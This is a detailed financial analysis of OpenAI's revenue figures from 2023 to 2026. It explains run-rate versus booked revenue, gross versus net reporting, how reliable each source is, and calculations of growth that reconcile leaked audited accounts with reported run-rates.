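# OpenAI's revenue growth, 2023 to 2025: the figures and what they show

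## What OpenAI's revenue figures measure and where they come from

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Between 2023 and 2025 it earned money in three main ways. People and businesses paid for ChatGPT subscriptions. Developers and firms paid by volume to run OpenAI's models inside their own software through its API (application programming interface). Microsoft, a large investor, paid to license OpenAI's technology. OpenAI did not begin testing ads in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

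Accounts of OpenAI's growth often combine two different measures of revenue when they cite $1.3 billion for 2023, $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13 billion for 2025. The $1.3 billion is a run-rate, also called annualized revenue, which is revenue from a short recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. The Information, a technology news site, reported it for mid-October 2023 and defined it as the prior month's revenue multiplied by 12. The other two figures are booked revenue, which is revenue recorded under accounting rules for a period that has ended, here the calendar years 2024 and 2025. The blogger Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took them from OpenAI's audited accounts, where the 2025 figure is $13.07 billion.

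The first number describes one month and the others describe whole years. The difference is large for a company growing this fast, because a run-rate multiplies the latest and usually biggest month by twelve, while booked revenue also counts the smaller months at the start of the year. OpenAI's booked revenue for 2023 was probably well under $1.3 billion, since its run-rate was only about $1 billion that summer, according to The Information. Mixing the two measures therefore understates growth from 2023 to 2024. The error is easy to miss because dividing the last number by the first gives about ten, the same multiple that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, claims for run-rates alone in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026).

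A third label, ARR, strictly stands for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of active subscriptions. Much of OpenAI's revenue is not recurring in that sense, because API customers pay for what they use and can use less next month. The press and OpenAI use "ARR" anyway, nearly always to mean the run-rate.

### Turning a month into a year

The basic formula is short:

run-rate = one month's revenue × 12

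In July 2025 The Information put OpenAI's run-rate at $12 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI hits $12 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2025) noted that this implies revenue of $1 billion a month. Converting a run-rate back to a monthly figure is useful because the monthly figure is what was actually measured. According to the same report, revenue roughly doubled over the first seven months of the year. If monthly revenue climbed steadily from about $0.5 billion to $1 billion, OpenAI took in a little over $5 billion in those seven months, less than half the $12 billion run-rate.

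It is not entirely clear how OpenAI chooses the month or what it multiplies by. A company spokesperson described the June 2025 figure as current monthly revenue times 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue*. Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, gives the same definition but adds "loosely speaking". If revenue builds up daily, multiplying February's total by 12 counts 336 days of revenue, while multiplying March's counts 372.

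In early 2026, OpenAI calculated its annual run-rate by multiplying the last four weeks' revenue by 13, which covers a full 52 weeks, according to an article in The Information that cited a person with direct knowledge of the company's finances. An earlier account, which Ben's Bites relayed from The Information in March 2026 when the $25 billion run-rate was reported, gave the multiplier as 12, which would cover only 48 weeks. Using 13 instead of 12 raises the run-rate by 8.3%, or about $2 billion at this scale.

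A different description appeared in December 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' usage over a full year, based on their recent activity. The subscription part is closer to ARR in the strict sense, while the usage part is a forecast. The total should be close to the result of the four-week method if the projection holds recent usage flat, and higher if it assumes growth, but outsiders can't tell which it does.

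Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run-rate, and points out that companies may base a run-rate on a quarter, a month or even a single day.

The length of that base period can matter more than the multiplier. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) estimated that the run-rate would have been about $30 billion, instead of $25 billion, if OpenAI had annualized only its latest, peak week. More recently, in early December 2026, Friar said that ChatGPT's ad business had reached a $3 billion run-rate after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A third of the new run-rate therefore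 assumes that the holiday increase lasts all year.

### What the run-rate leaves out

Two revenue figures calculated the same way can still differ because they count different sales. When OpenAI announced a run-rate of $10 billion in June 2025, a spokesperson told CNBC that it included consumer products, business products and the API, but excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. Excluding one-time deals makes sense because a deal that fell in the measured month would otherwise be counted twelve times.

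Booked revenue has no such exclusions. In 2025 Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million and SoftBank, another big investor, paid it $867 million, according to Zitron. *OpenAI, adding it up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, includes both sums in the $13.07 billion total, of which they make up about 9%. It is unclear how much of that $1.17 billion a run-rate would exclude, because Zitron does not report what the two companies were paying for, and SoftBank may have bought ordinary subscriptions. Judging by the size of these payments, the exclusions could plausibly change an annual comparison by several percent, but would not account for the difference between $13 billion and $20 billion.

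What OpenAI counts as revenue may also have changed over time. By March 2026 it was counting a 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which cites The Information. If that share is what the spokesperson had called licensing revenue nine months earlier, the 2026 figure includes revenue that the 2025 figure left out. The public descriptions are not precise enough to show whether the two are the same.

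### Gross and net, and the $70 billion that became $50 billion

The biggest source of confusion in OpenAI's recent numbers is how it reports sales through partners such as Azure. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. This is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, which means it records only its own share. The Decoder puts that share at 20% for Azure, so OpenAI would record $20. The seller's profit is the same under both methods, but in this example revenue is five times higher under gross reporting.

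OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20% of its own revenue but, according to The Decoder, reports that revenue before deducting Microsoft's share. A $100 subscription that OpenAI sells directly therefore counts as $100 of revenue.

The accounting question is which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says this depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

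Whether OpenAI's revenue figures included partners' sales in full was a question mainly for specialists until the autumn of 2026. On September 29, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios, from unnamed sources, that the run-rate had reached almost $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion. The business had not changed between the two reports. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained the same day that the higher figure came from information shared with investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic, so it had been "grossed up" to include partners' sales in full. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the same explanation but cites the earlier figure as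 $68 billion.

Investors still reacted badly. Wheatley reports that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day, while Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5% and the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8%.

If OpenAI keeps 20% of every partner sale, the $20 billion missing from the net figure is the other 80%. Partners would then have been selling OpenAI's models at a rate of roughly $25 billion a year, of which the net figure would include $5 billion. The true split depends on contract terms that are not public. Still, it helps explain why the choice of method matters so much more for OpenAI than for its rival Anthropic. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue by only 6% to 10%, which suggests that Anthropic keeps most of what its partners' customers pay.

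September's $70 billion run-rate does not belong in a series with OpenAI's earlier figures, because it was calculated on a different basis. In August 2026 OpenAI had given its run-rate as $40 billion, which Axios treated as a net figure. Comparing the two would suggest growth of 75% in a matter of weeks. On the net basis, the run-rate rose 25%, to about $50 billion, and was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini relays.

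### How far to trust each kind of source

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish regular accounts, so nearly every figure reaches the public second-hand. The best evidence available is its audited accounts, which an outside auditor has checked against accounting rules. They establish how much revenue OpenAI booked in 2024 and in 2025, but they don't show the pace of sales in December and can't be used to check a run-rate without further work. The accounts were also leaked, not published. Zitron viewed them and the Financial Times verified them independently, which is good support, but Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on numbers she had not seen herself and expected final versions to come out with a stock-market listing. OpenAI now plans that listing for 2027.

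OpenAI also discloses figures to shareholders. The Next Web reports that at a meeting in August 2026, Friar told them about the $40 billion run-rate and said that July revenue had risen 20% from the previous month. Executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits, so such figures deserve some weight. A disclosure can also establish that OpenAI stands behind a number. But the $70 billion episode began with information prepared for investors, and because the company chooses the measure, a figure may not be comparable with last quarter's.

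Signed public statements rank a little lower because they are written for a general audience and tend to give rounder figures. Friar's January 2026 post gives the 2025 run-rate as "$20B+" in the sentence that Sherwood News quotes. That sentence commits the company to at least $20 billion, but it does not give the exact figure or define ARR.

Spoken remarks are even less precise, including those made on the record. In a podcast at the end of October 2025, an investor asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI booked $13.07 billion for 2025, so his reply was wrong if he meant revenue for the calendar year, but probably right if he meant the run-rate that autumn. He did not say which measure he meant, so the remark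 cannot support either figure.

Leaked remarks to staff have the same weakness, and the reader also depends on somebody's retelling. In June 2024 The Information reported that Altman had told employees the run-rate was $3.4 billion. Altman certainly had access to the books, which makes the figure credible for that date. But a chief executive addressing staff has reasons to present the best available number, and The Information did not say which sales the figure covered.

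Unnamed sources rank lowest, yet much of the run-rate record comes from them, including the $1.3 billion figure for 2023, which came from two people with knowledge of it. Other newsrooms often cannot check such reports. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* noted that Reuters could not verify the $25 billion figure for early 2026. Unnamed sources have still been fairly accurate about the amount of revenue. Sources told CNBC that OpenAI generated $13.1 billion in 2025, and The Daily Upside repeated that figure months before Zitron published the audited $13.07 billion. They have been less reliable about how figures were calculated. The multiplier of 12 needed correcting within weeks, and the first report of $70 billion did not mention that the figure included partners' sales in full.

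## Building the 2023 to 2025 series and calculating how fast it grew

No single source covers OpenAI's run-rate from 2023 to 2025, so a series has to combine leaked figures with company statements. The Information reported most of the early figures, beginning in late August 2023 with a run-rate of more than $1 billion a year, or over $80 million a month. Earlier forecasts had OpenAI reaching $1 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2023). The company took in $28 million in all of 2022, before it charged for ChatGPT.

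The later figures come from more scattered sources. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* gives the company's figure for June 2025 and one for December 2024. DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI said to have hit $12b in annualised revenue* repeats The Information's figure for July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on AI companies, gives one for August. For the end of 2025, Friar's January 2026 post gives "$20B+", and RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* repeats a more exact number from The Information.

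| Date | Run-rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 billion | The Information |
| October 2023 | $1.3 billion | The Information |
| December 2023 | $1.6 billion | The Information |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion | The Information, from Altman's remarks to staff |
| December 2024 | $5.5 billion | Daily Sabah |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | Daily Sabah, from the company |
| July 2025 | $12 billion | The Information, via DealStreetAsia |
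| August 2025 | $13 billion | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | above $20 billion | Friar |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Information, via RTÉ |

Part of the 20% increase from June to July 2025 may come from a change in what the figure covers. The $10 billion figure for June excludes Microsoft licensing and large one-time deals, while the report of $12 billion for July mentions no exclusions.

### Where the year-end figures disagree

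The Information published its $1.6 billion figure on December 30, 2023, and Joseph repeated it for Reuters in *OpenAI annualized revenue tops $1.6 billion*. December was not yet over, so the figure most likely annualizes November's revenue. Friar's post, two years later, gives $2 billion for 2023. The Irish Times (2024) had already carried a Financial Times report that the run-rate hit $2 billion in December 2023, according to two people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances.

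Timing may explain part of the gap. The run-rate rose 23% between the October and December reports, or about 11% a month. Another month at that pace would have raised it from $1.6 billion to just under $1.8 billion, closing a little less than half the gap to $2 billion. But the Financial Times also based the run-rate on the previous month. If its sources calculated it in December from November's revenue, the two reports describe the same month and timing explains none of the gap.

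Rounding is a simpler explanation for Friar's $2 billion figure. She uses whole billions throughout, and $1.6 billion rounds to $2 billion just as $5.5 billion rounds to $6 billion. Rounding explains the Financial Times figure less well, because the paper wrote that revenue had "surpassed" $2 billion. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, so the safest figure to quote for the end of 2023 is "between $1.6 billion and $2 billion".

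The choice of starting figure affects other growth claims. In June 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's run-rate had more than doubled in about six months, to $3.4 billion. That is true if the run-rate started at $1.6 billion, but if it started at $2 billion, the increase was only 70%.

OpenAI's own statements differ more for the end of 2024. Friar gives $6 billion. Ten weeks after her post, OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round and wrote, "By the end of 2024 we were generating $1B per quarter." That is an annual run-rate of $4 billion, a third less than Friar's figure.

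Monthly revenue helps to reconcile the "$1B per quarter" figure with December's $5.5 billion run-rate. Willison (2024) quotes a New York Times report, based on OpenAI's financial documents, that put revenue at $300 million in August 2024, a run-rate of $3.6 billion. To reach a run-rate of $5.5 billion by December, monthly revenue had to rise to about $458 million. If it rose in equal steps, fourth-quarter revenue was about $1.26 billion, which rounds to $1 billion. A December run-rate of $6 billion would raise the quarter to $1.35 billion, which still rounds to $1 billion.

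The statements are compatible only because "$1B per quarter" is a very loose rounding and a quarterly figure averages in the quarter's weaker months. Multiplying it by four therefore doesn't give a reliable run-rate for OpenAI. Epoch AI's introduction to its company data uses a different figure, $5 billion at the start of 2025, which is almost exactly what a quarter of $1.26 billion would annualize to.

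### Annual growth depends on the starting figure

Growth compounds, so a tenfold increase over two years is not fivefold growth a year. The calculation takes a root:

annual growth multiple = (end / start)^(1 / years)

With Friar's figures, which run from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025:

($20 billion / $2 billion)^(1/2) = 3.2

With The Information's figures for the same two dates:

($21.4 billion / $1.6 billion)^(1/2) = 3.7

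And from the October 2023 figure to Friar's for the end of 2025:

($20 billion / $1.3 billion)^(1/2.2) = 3.4

The exponent in the last line accounts for the extra two and a half months between mid-October and the end of the year. Treating the period as exactly two years would give 3.9x instead of 3.4x.

A growth multiple of 3.2x a year is an increase of 220%, not 320%. At that rate, revenue rises about 10% a month and doubles roughly every seven months. Dating a figure one month off therefore makes it wrong by about 10%, which is a good reason not to quote the annual multiple to two decimal places. Friar's rounding adds more uncertainty. If her $2 billion was rounded from a figure between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion, growth to $20 billion could have been between 2.8x and 3.7x a year.

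Mixing sources can make growth appear to slow in 2025, even though each source on its own shows it speeding up. In Friar's series, the run-rate grew 3.0x in 2024 and 3.3x in 2025. In the press figures in the table, it grew 3.4x and then 3.9x. Combining the press figure of $1.6 billion for 2023 with Friar's figures for the other two years gives 3.8x followed by 3.3x.

Dividing the $13 billion of booked revenue for 2025 by the $1.3 billion run-rate of October 2023 is a more serious mistake, and the result matches Friar's tenfold growth only by coincidence. A full year's revenue reflects the run-rate around the middle of the year, and OpenAI's run-rate had reached $13 billion by August 2025. The division therefore measures growth over about 22 months, from October 2023 to August 2025, and leaves out the last months of 2025, when the run-rate rose by at least another $7 billion. A tenfold increase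 over 22 months is 3.5x a year. Comparing the run-rates of October 2023 and the end of 2025 gives a total multiple of 15 or 16.

### Epoch AI's fit

Each of these calculations uses only a start and an end figure. Epoch AI instead fitted growth curves to all the published figures, so that no single report determines the result. Its data come from company statements and press reports, which it rates "Confident" or "Likely" depending on who made the claim and how specific it was. The figures are not all measured the same way. According to Epoch AI's documentation, some reports describe annual recurring revenue, and the group calculated some of the annualized figures from quarterly revenue.

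Epoch AI compared two models. In the first, revenue grows at one constant rate throughout. In the second, it grows at one rate up to some date and at another rate afterwards. The second model will always fit at least as well because it is more flexible, so the group used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether the extra flexibility was worth having. The standard formula is:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

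Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. The second model has two more parameters, another growth rate and the date of the break, and each adds ln(n) to its score. Its score is therefore lower only if the data are more than n times as probable under it as under the first model. With 15 data points, they would have to be more than 15 times as probable.

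The two-rate model performed best, with a break at the end of 2023. From March 2023 until the break, revenue grew 13.8x a year (90% interval 9.5x to 20.0x). From then until August 2025, it grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 3.0x to 3.4x). Epoch AI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, drawing 5,000 random samples from its data points and measuring how much the results varied.

A break around then is plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes OpenAI's models before ChatGPT as a niche product earning at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then caused use to surge at a rate that could not continue.

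The first number is much less certain than the second. According to the New York Times report that Willison quotes, revenue in August 2024 was 1,700% higher than at the beginning of 2023. That implies early-2023 revenue of about $17 million a month, or a run-rate of $200 million. Growth from there to between $1.6 billion and $2 billion by the end of 2023 is 8x to 10x, which is at or below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

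The 3.2x estimate is firmer, but its narrow interval reflects only the scatter of the data points, not a possible error in the revenue level at the break, for which Epoch AI uses $2 billion. Calculating growth from just that figure and the $13 billion of August 2025 gives 3.3x a year. Starting from $1.6 billion instead gives 3.8x, well outside the interval. A fit through all the points would shift by less than that, because the changed figure would be only one of them.

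In a later comparison with Anthropic, Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to OpenAI's figures from the date OpenAI first reported $1 billion, and got 3.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.3x to 3.6x. The fit starts in the summer of 2023, so it includes several months of faster growth, which probably explains some of the difference. The curve matched the data closely, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but a steeply rising series can fit this well even if its growth rate changed. Anthropic's curve had an R² of 0.98, and Epoch AI still found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed partway through.

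### Testing the trend on later figures

Along with its first fit, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and both year-end figures show that it did. Growth of 3.2x a year from $13 billion in August gives about $21 billion five months later. The forecast would have failed if growth had fallen below roughly 2.8x a year, so it was a real test, though over a short period.

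The table compares OpenAI's run-rates in 2026 with $21.4 billion growing at 3.2x a year. RTÉ reported a run-rate of $25 billion at the end of February. In August, co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in an internal message that it had reached $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story, gives almost $50 billion for September. Other reports gave $70 billion for the same month, but that figure counted partners' sales in full, as Mills explained, so it can't be compared with the others. For the end of November, Forlini cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of roughly $50 billion.

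| Date | Trend at 3.2x a year | Reported run-rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | $26 billion | $25 billion | RTÉ |
| Early August 2026 | $43 billion | $40 billion | Axios |
| End of September 2026 | $51 billion | almost $50 billion | KSL |
| End of November 2026 | $62 billion | about $50 billion | Forlini |

The reported figures stayed within about 7% of the trend until September, but were about 20% below it by the end of November. Uncertainty about the growth rate can't fully explain that gap, because even 3.0x a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, would give $59 billion. Since the end of 2025, the run-rate has grown at a rate of about 2.5x a year.

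The table makes the first nine months look smoother than they were. Reuters gives OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter as $6.7 billion, which annualizes to about $27 billion, below the trend of $33 billion for the middle of that quarter. Revenue had barely grown since February. Landymore reports that it then grew 50% between the second and third quarters. The autumn plateau is therefore the second pause of 2026. Since the first ended in a surge, two flat months are weak evidence that fast growth is over. You and Bye had warned in August against taking growth rates within a year literally, because the dates and amounts in such reports are too uncertain.

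Whether $50 billion is a disappointment also depends on which target it is compared with. Epoch AI's comparison with Anthropic cites reporting that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of only about 2.2x in 2026. If that referred to the run-rate, the target was about $47 billion by the end of December, which OpenAI has already passed. But Forlini reports that November came in about 20% below internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. OpenAI seems to have raised its target during the year to almost exactly the level implied by the old trend.

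The main reported cause of the slowdown is the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Forlini and Landymore both summarize the Wall Street Journal, but Forlini writes that the model is "at least partially to blame", while Landymore says the trouble is "largely" due to it. Forlini notes that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. Landymore adds that customers have not increased their spending, which describes the plateau more than it explains it.

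Forlini also points to competition from Anthropic, whose gains among business customers could well have held back OpenAI's sales in October and November. She mentions Google and Amazon too, but Google released its Neon model in late November and Amazon released Ergo in December, too late to have much effect.

OpenAI did not dispute the figure in the statements that Forlini and Landymore quote. It told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", that its enterprise run-rate had doubled in the third quarter, and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". The enterprise growth doesn't contradict the plateau because it came earlier. Advertising is growing now, but from a small base. The extra $1 billion of annualized ad revenue that Friar reported after Cyber Monday would add 2% to a run-rate of $50 billion.

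## Checking the run-rate against the accounts and splitting it by product

OpenAI's run-rate passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, but it booked $13.07 billion in revenue for the year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* attributed the difference to "funky business math". Most of the difference arises because the booked total includes months when revenue was lower, and a short formula shows how large it should be. We can therefore use the booked figures to check the run-rates, which otherwise rest on leaks and company statements.

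| Period | Booked revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1 billion | a remark by Friar |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | audited accounts |
| First half of 2025 | $4.3 billion | The Information |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | audited accounts |

Booked revenue grew about 3.7x in 2024 and 3.5x in 2025. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half, about twice the first-half figure.

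The half-year figure is unaudited, but it supports the 2024 total. The Information described it as about 16% more than OpenAI generated in all of 2024, according to Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* (2025). Dividing $4.3 billion by 1.16 gives $3.7 billion, the number that later appeared in the accounts. (Zitron took 16% off $4.3 billion instead, which gives $3.6 billion.)

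### How the accounts became public

Zitron published the audited figures in mid-June 2026 after sharing them with the Financial Times. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, people familiar with the matter confirmed them. OpenAI declined to comment.

Reuters and several other outlets then repeated the numbers and credited only the Financial Times, as the Pixel Envy blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* complained. Their stories all rely on the documents that Zitron obtained, so they don't independently confirm the numbers.

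OpenAI had not published an official version of the leaked accounts by late October 2026. It had filed confidentially for a listing in the month of the leak but had not yet published its prospectus, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*.

### From run-rate to booked revenue

Suppose the run-rate starts the year at A, ends it at B and grows by the same percentage every month. Part of the way through the year, it is:

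run-rate at time t = A × (B / A)^t

Here t runs from 0 on January 1 to 1 on December 31. Booked revenue is the average of the run-rate over the whole year, which works out to:

booked revenue = (B − A) / ln(B / A)

The "ln" is the natural logarithm. For a run-rate that rises from $2 billion to $6 billion, the formula gives $4 billion / 1.10, or $3.6 billion. Averaging the two figures would give $4 billion, which is too high because a run-rate growing by a constant percentage is below that average for more than half the year.

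| Year | Run-rates used | Predicted | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2 billion to $6 billion (Friar) | $3.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2024 | $1.6 billion to $5.5 billion (press) | $3.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $6 billion to $20 billion (Friar) | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
| 2025 | $5.5 billion to $21.4 billion (press) | $11.7 billion | $13.07 billion |

Booked revenue came in above all four predictions. This is reassuring, because it would have come in below them if OpenAI had been inflating its run-rates.

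For 2024, the accounts fit Friar's run-rates better than they fit the press figures, but this doesn't settle whether 2023 ended at $1.6 billion or $2 billion. The press figures fall short of booked revenue by 14% in 2024 and by 10% in 2025, so they may run low for a reason unrelated to the starting point.

The formula can also be used to check Friar's remark about 2023, for which the leak gives no figure. The New York Times report that Willison quotes implies a run-rate of about $200 million at the start of that year. Growth was too uneven for a single calculation, so we apply the formula first from the start of the year to the summer, when the run-rate was $1 billion, and then from the summer to the end of the year. This gives total revenue of $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion, which is consistent with "about $1 billion" as a round number.

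### Why 2025 came in higher than predicted

The gap for 2025 is about $1.4 billion on the press figures. An understated year-end run-rate is unlikely to explain it. To produce $13.07 billion in revenue from a start of $5.5 billion, the run-rate would have had to reach $25 billion to $26 billion by year-end, more than The Information reported two months later.

The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was generating $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, which is probably a rounding of the $1.8 billion a month behind the $21.4 billion run-rate. If the figure were exactly $2 billion, the run-rate would be $24 billion and the prediction would rise to $12.6 billion. But monthly revenue would then have fallen after December, because Pixel Envy puts revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month.

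Timing is a better explanation. The formula requires the run-rate on the first and last days of the year, but a run-rate based on December's revenue roughly describes the level in the middle of the month. OpenAI was growing about 12% a month in 2025, so the level at the end of December was about 6% higher. Raising both inputs by 6% lifts the prediction to $12.4 billion and closes half the gap. If both year-end figures were instead based on November's revenue, the prediction would be $13.9 billion, which is too high. The month used for each figure is not public, and a difference of a few weeks is enough to create or remove the whole gap.

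After the timing correction, about $0.7 billion of the gap remains. Revenue that the run-rate leaves out, such as Microsoft licensing and large one-time deals, could explain it, though this is an inference from the size of the payments. It would take all of the $303 million that Microsoft paid in 2025 and a little under half of what SoftBank paid. Together the two companies paid $1.17 billion, which would cover most of the original gap if the run-rate left it all out. If the run-rate counted SoftBank as an ordinary customer, Microsoft's payments alone would explain less than a quarter of the original gap.

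The third possibility is that growth was uneven, with a jump early enough to add several months of higher revenue. The run-rates reported up to August show little sign of such a jump. Steady growth from $5.5 billion to $21.4 billion would have produced run-rates of about $10 billion in early June, $12 billion at the end of July and $13.6 billion at the end of August. The reported figures were $10 billion, $12 billion and $13 billion. The series has no comparable figures between August and December, so a jump in September or October could have gone unnoticed.

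The half-year figures don't point to a single burst either. Steady growth would have produced $3.9 billion in the first half and $7.8 billion in the second, and booked revenue was higher than that by 9% and 13% respectively. One big deal would have raised revenue mostly in one half, so the similar gaps fit the timing explanation better, perhaps with some excluded revenue as well.

### Zitron's estimate from payments to Microsoft

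Seven months before the audited figures came out, Zitron published a much lower estimate of OpenAI's revenue, based on leaked documents showing what Microsoft received as its 20% share of that revenue. Zitron multiplied those payments by five to get at least $2.47 billion for 2024 and at least $4.33 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

| Period | Microsoft's share | Implied revenue | Booked revenue | Share as a percentage of booked revenue |
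|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $494 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion | 13% |
| First half of 2025 | $455 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion | 11% |

The estimate was two-thirds of booked revenue in 2024 and only about half in the first half of 2025. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, had pointed out a likely reason at the time. Microsoft also owes OpenAI roughly 20% of what it earns from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and that money had already been subtracted from the leaked payments. Multiplying them by five therefore gives a minimum for OpenAI's revenue.

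The audited accounts suggest that this is only part of the answer. A full 20% of revenue for the first half of 2025 would have been $860 million, about $405 million more than the documents showed. But Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the whole of 2025, so its payments in the first half can't explain the whole difference unless some of them appear elsewhere in the accounts, for instance as a reduction in costs. Part of OpenAI's revenue may have been exempt from the agreement, or the effective rate may have been below 20%, but the published figures don't show which.

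Zitron's wording, "at least", was correct, but in the same article he treated the minimum as evidence against the higher figures and wrote that he could see no path to the projected $13 billion for 2025. In an April 2026 article quoted by Pixel Envy, he called $13 billion "very unlikely" because OpenAI would have needed to earn $8 billion in a single quarter. That follows only if OpenAI earned just $4.33 billion in the first nine months. Two months later, Zitron's own exclusive report showed that the $13 billion figure was right.

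OpenAI's quarterly payments to Microsoft still give some evidence of how revenue grew during 2025. They rose 66% between the second and third quarters, from $248 million to $411 million, whereas steady growth would have raised them by about 40%. If the payments moved in line with revenue, OpenAI booked roughly $3.9 billion in the third quarter and $4.9 billion in the fourth, compared with $3.2 billion and $4.5 billion under steady growth. A summer jump in revenue would then account for much of the gap in the second half. This evidence is weak because the payments had already fallen from 13% of revenue to 11%, and a rebound in that percentage could also have raised them.

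### How subscriptions and API use produce revenue

The published audited figures don't divide revenue by product, so a split has to come from company remarks and investor documents. Before relying on those sources, it helps to know how each product earns money.

Subscription revenue is the number of payers multiplied by the price:

yearly subscription revenue = payers × monthly price × 12

API revenue is the number of tokens processed multiplied by the average price per token. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and its price varies by model. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, which is about 7.9 quadrillion a year. Revenue is hard to estimate from this volume without the average price, because the same traffic would bring in about $4 billion a year at 50 cents per million tokens and about $16 billion at $2.

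Only subscriptions are recurring in the strict sense. An API customer can lower its bill without canceling anything, by moving work to a cheaper model or rewriting its software to use fewer tokens. Friar described this kind of pressure in August 2026, when she told shareholders that business customers were now "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence", according to The Next Web. A price cut also reduces API revenue immediately unless customers use more.

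In documents it gave investors, OpenAI forecast 2024 revenue of $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from everything else, which would make ChatGPT 73% of the total. The forecast total of $3.7 billion matches the audited accounts. That makes the split more credible, but errors in the two parts could have offset each other.

### Checking the split with the number of payers

For 2025, the number of subscribers offers a way to estimate consumer revenue without relying on a stated split. About 35 million people were paying for ChatGPT in July 2025, on either the $20-a-month Plus plan or the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to a report from The Information that Reuters summarized and Cyprus Mail (2025) carried. Reuters could not immediately verify it. At the lower price:

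35 million × $20 × 12 = $8.4 billion a year

That is 70% of the $12 billion run-rate for the same month, close to ChatGPT's 73% share in the 2024 forecast.

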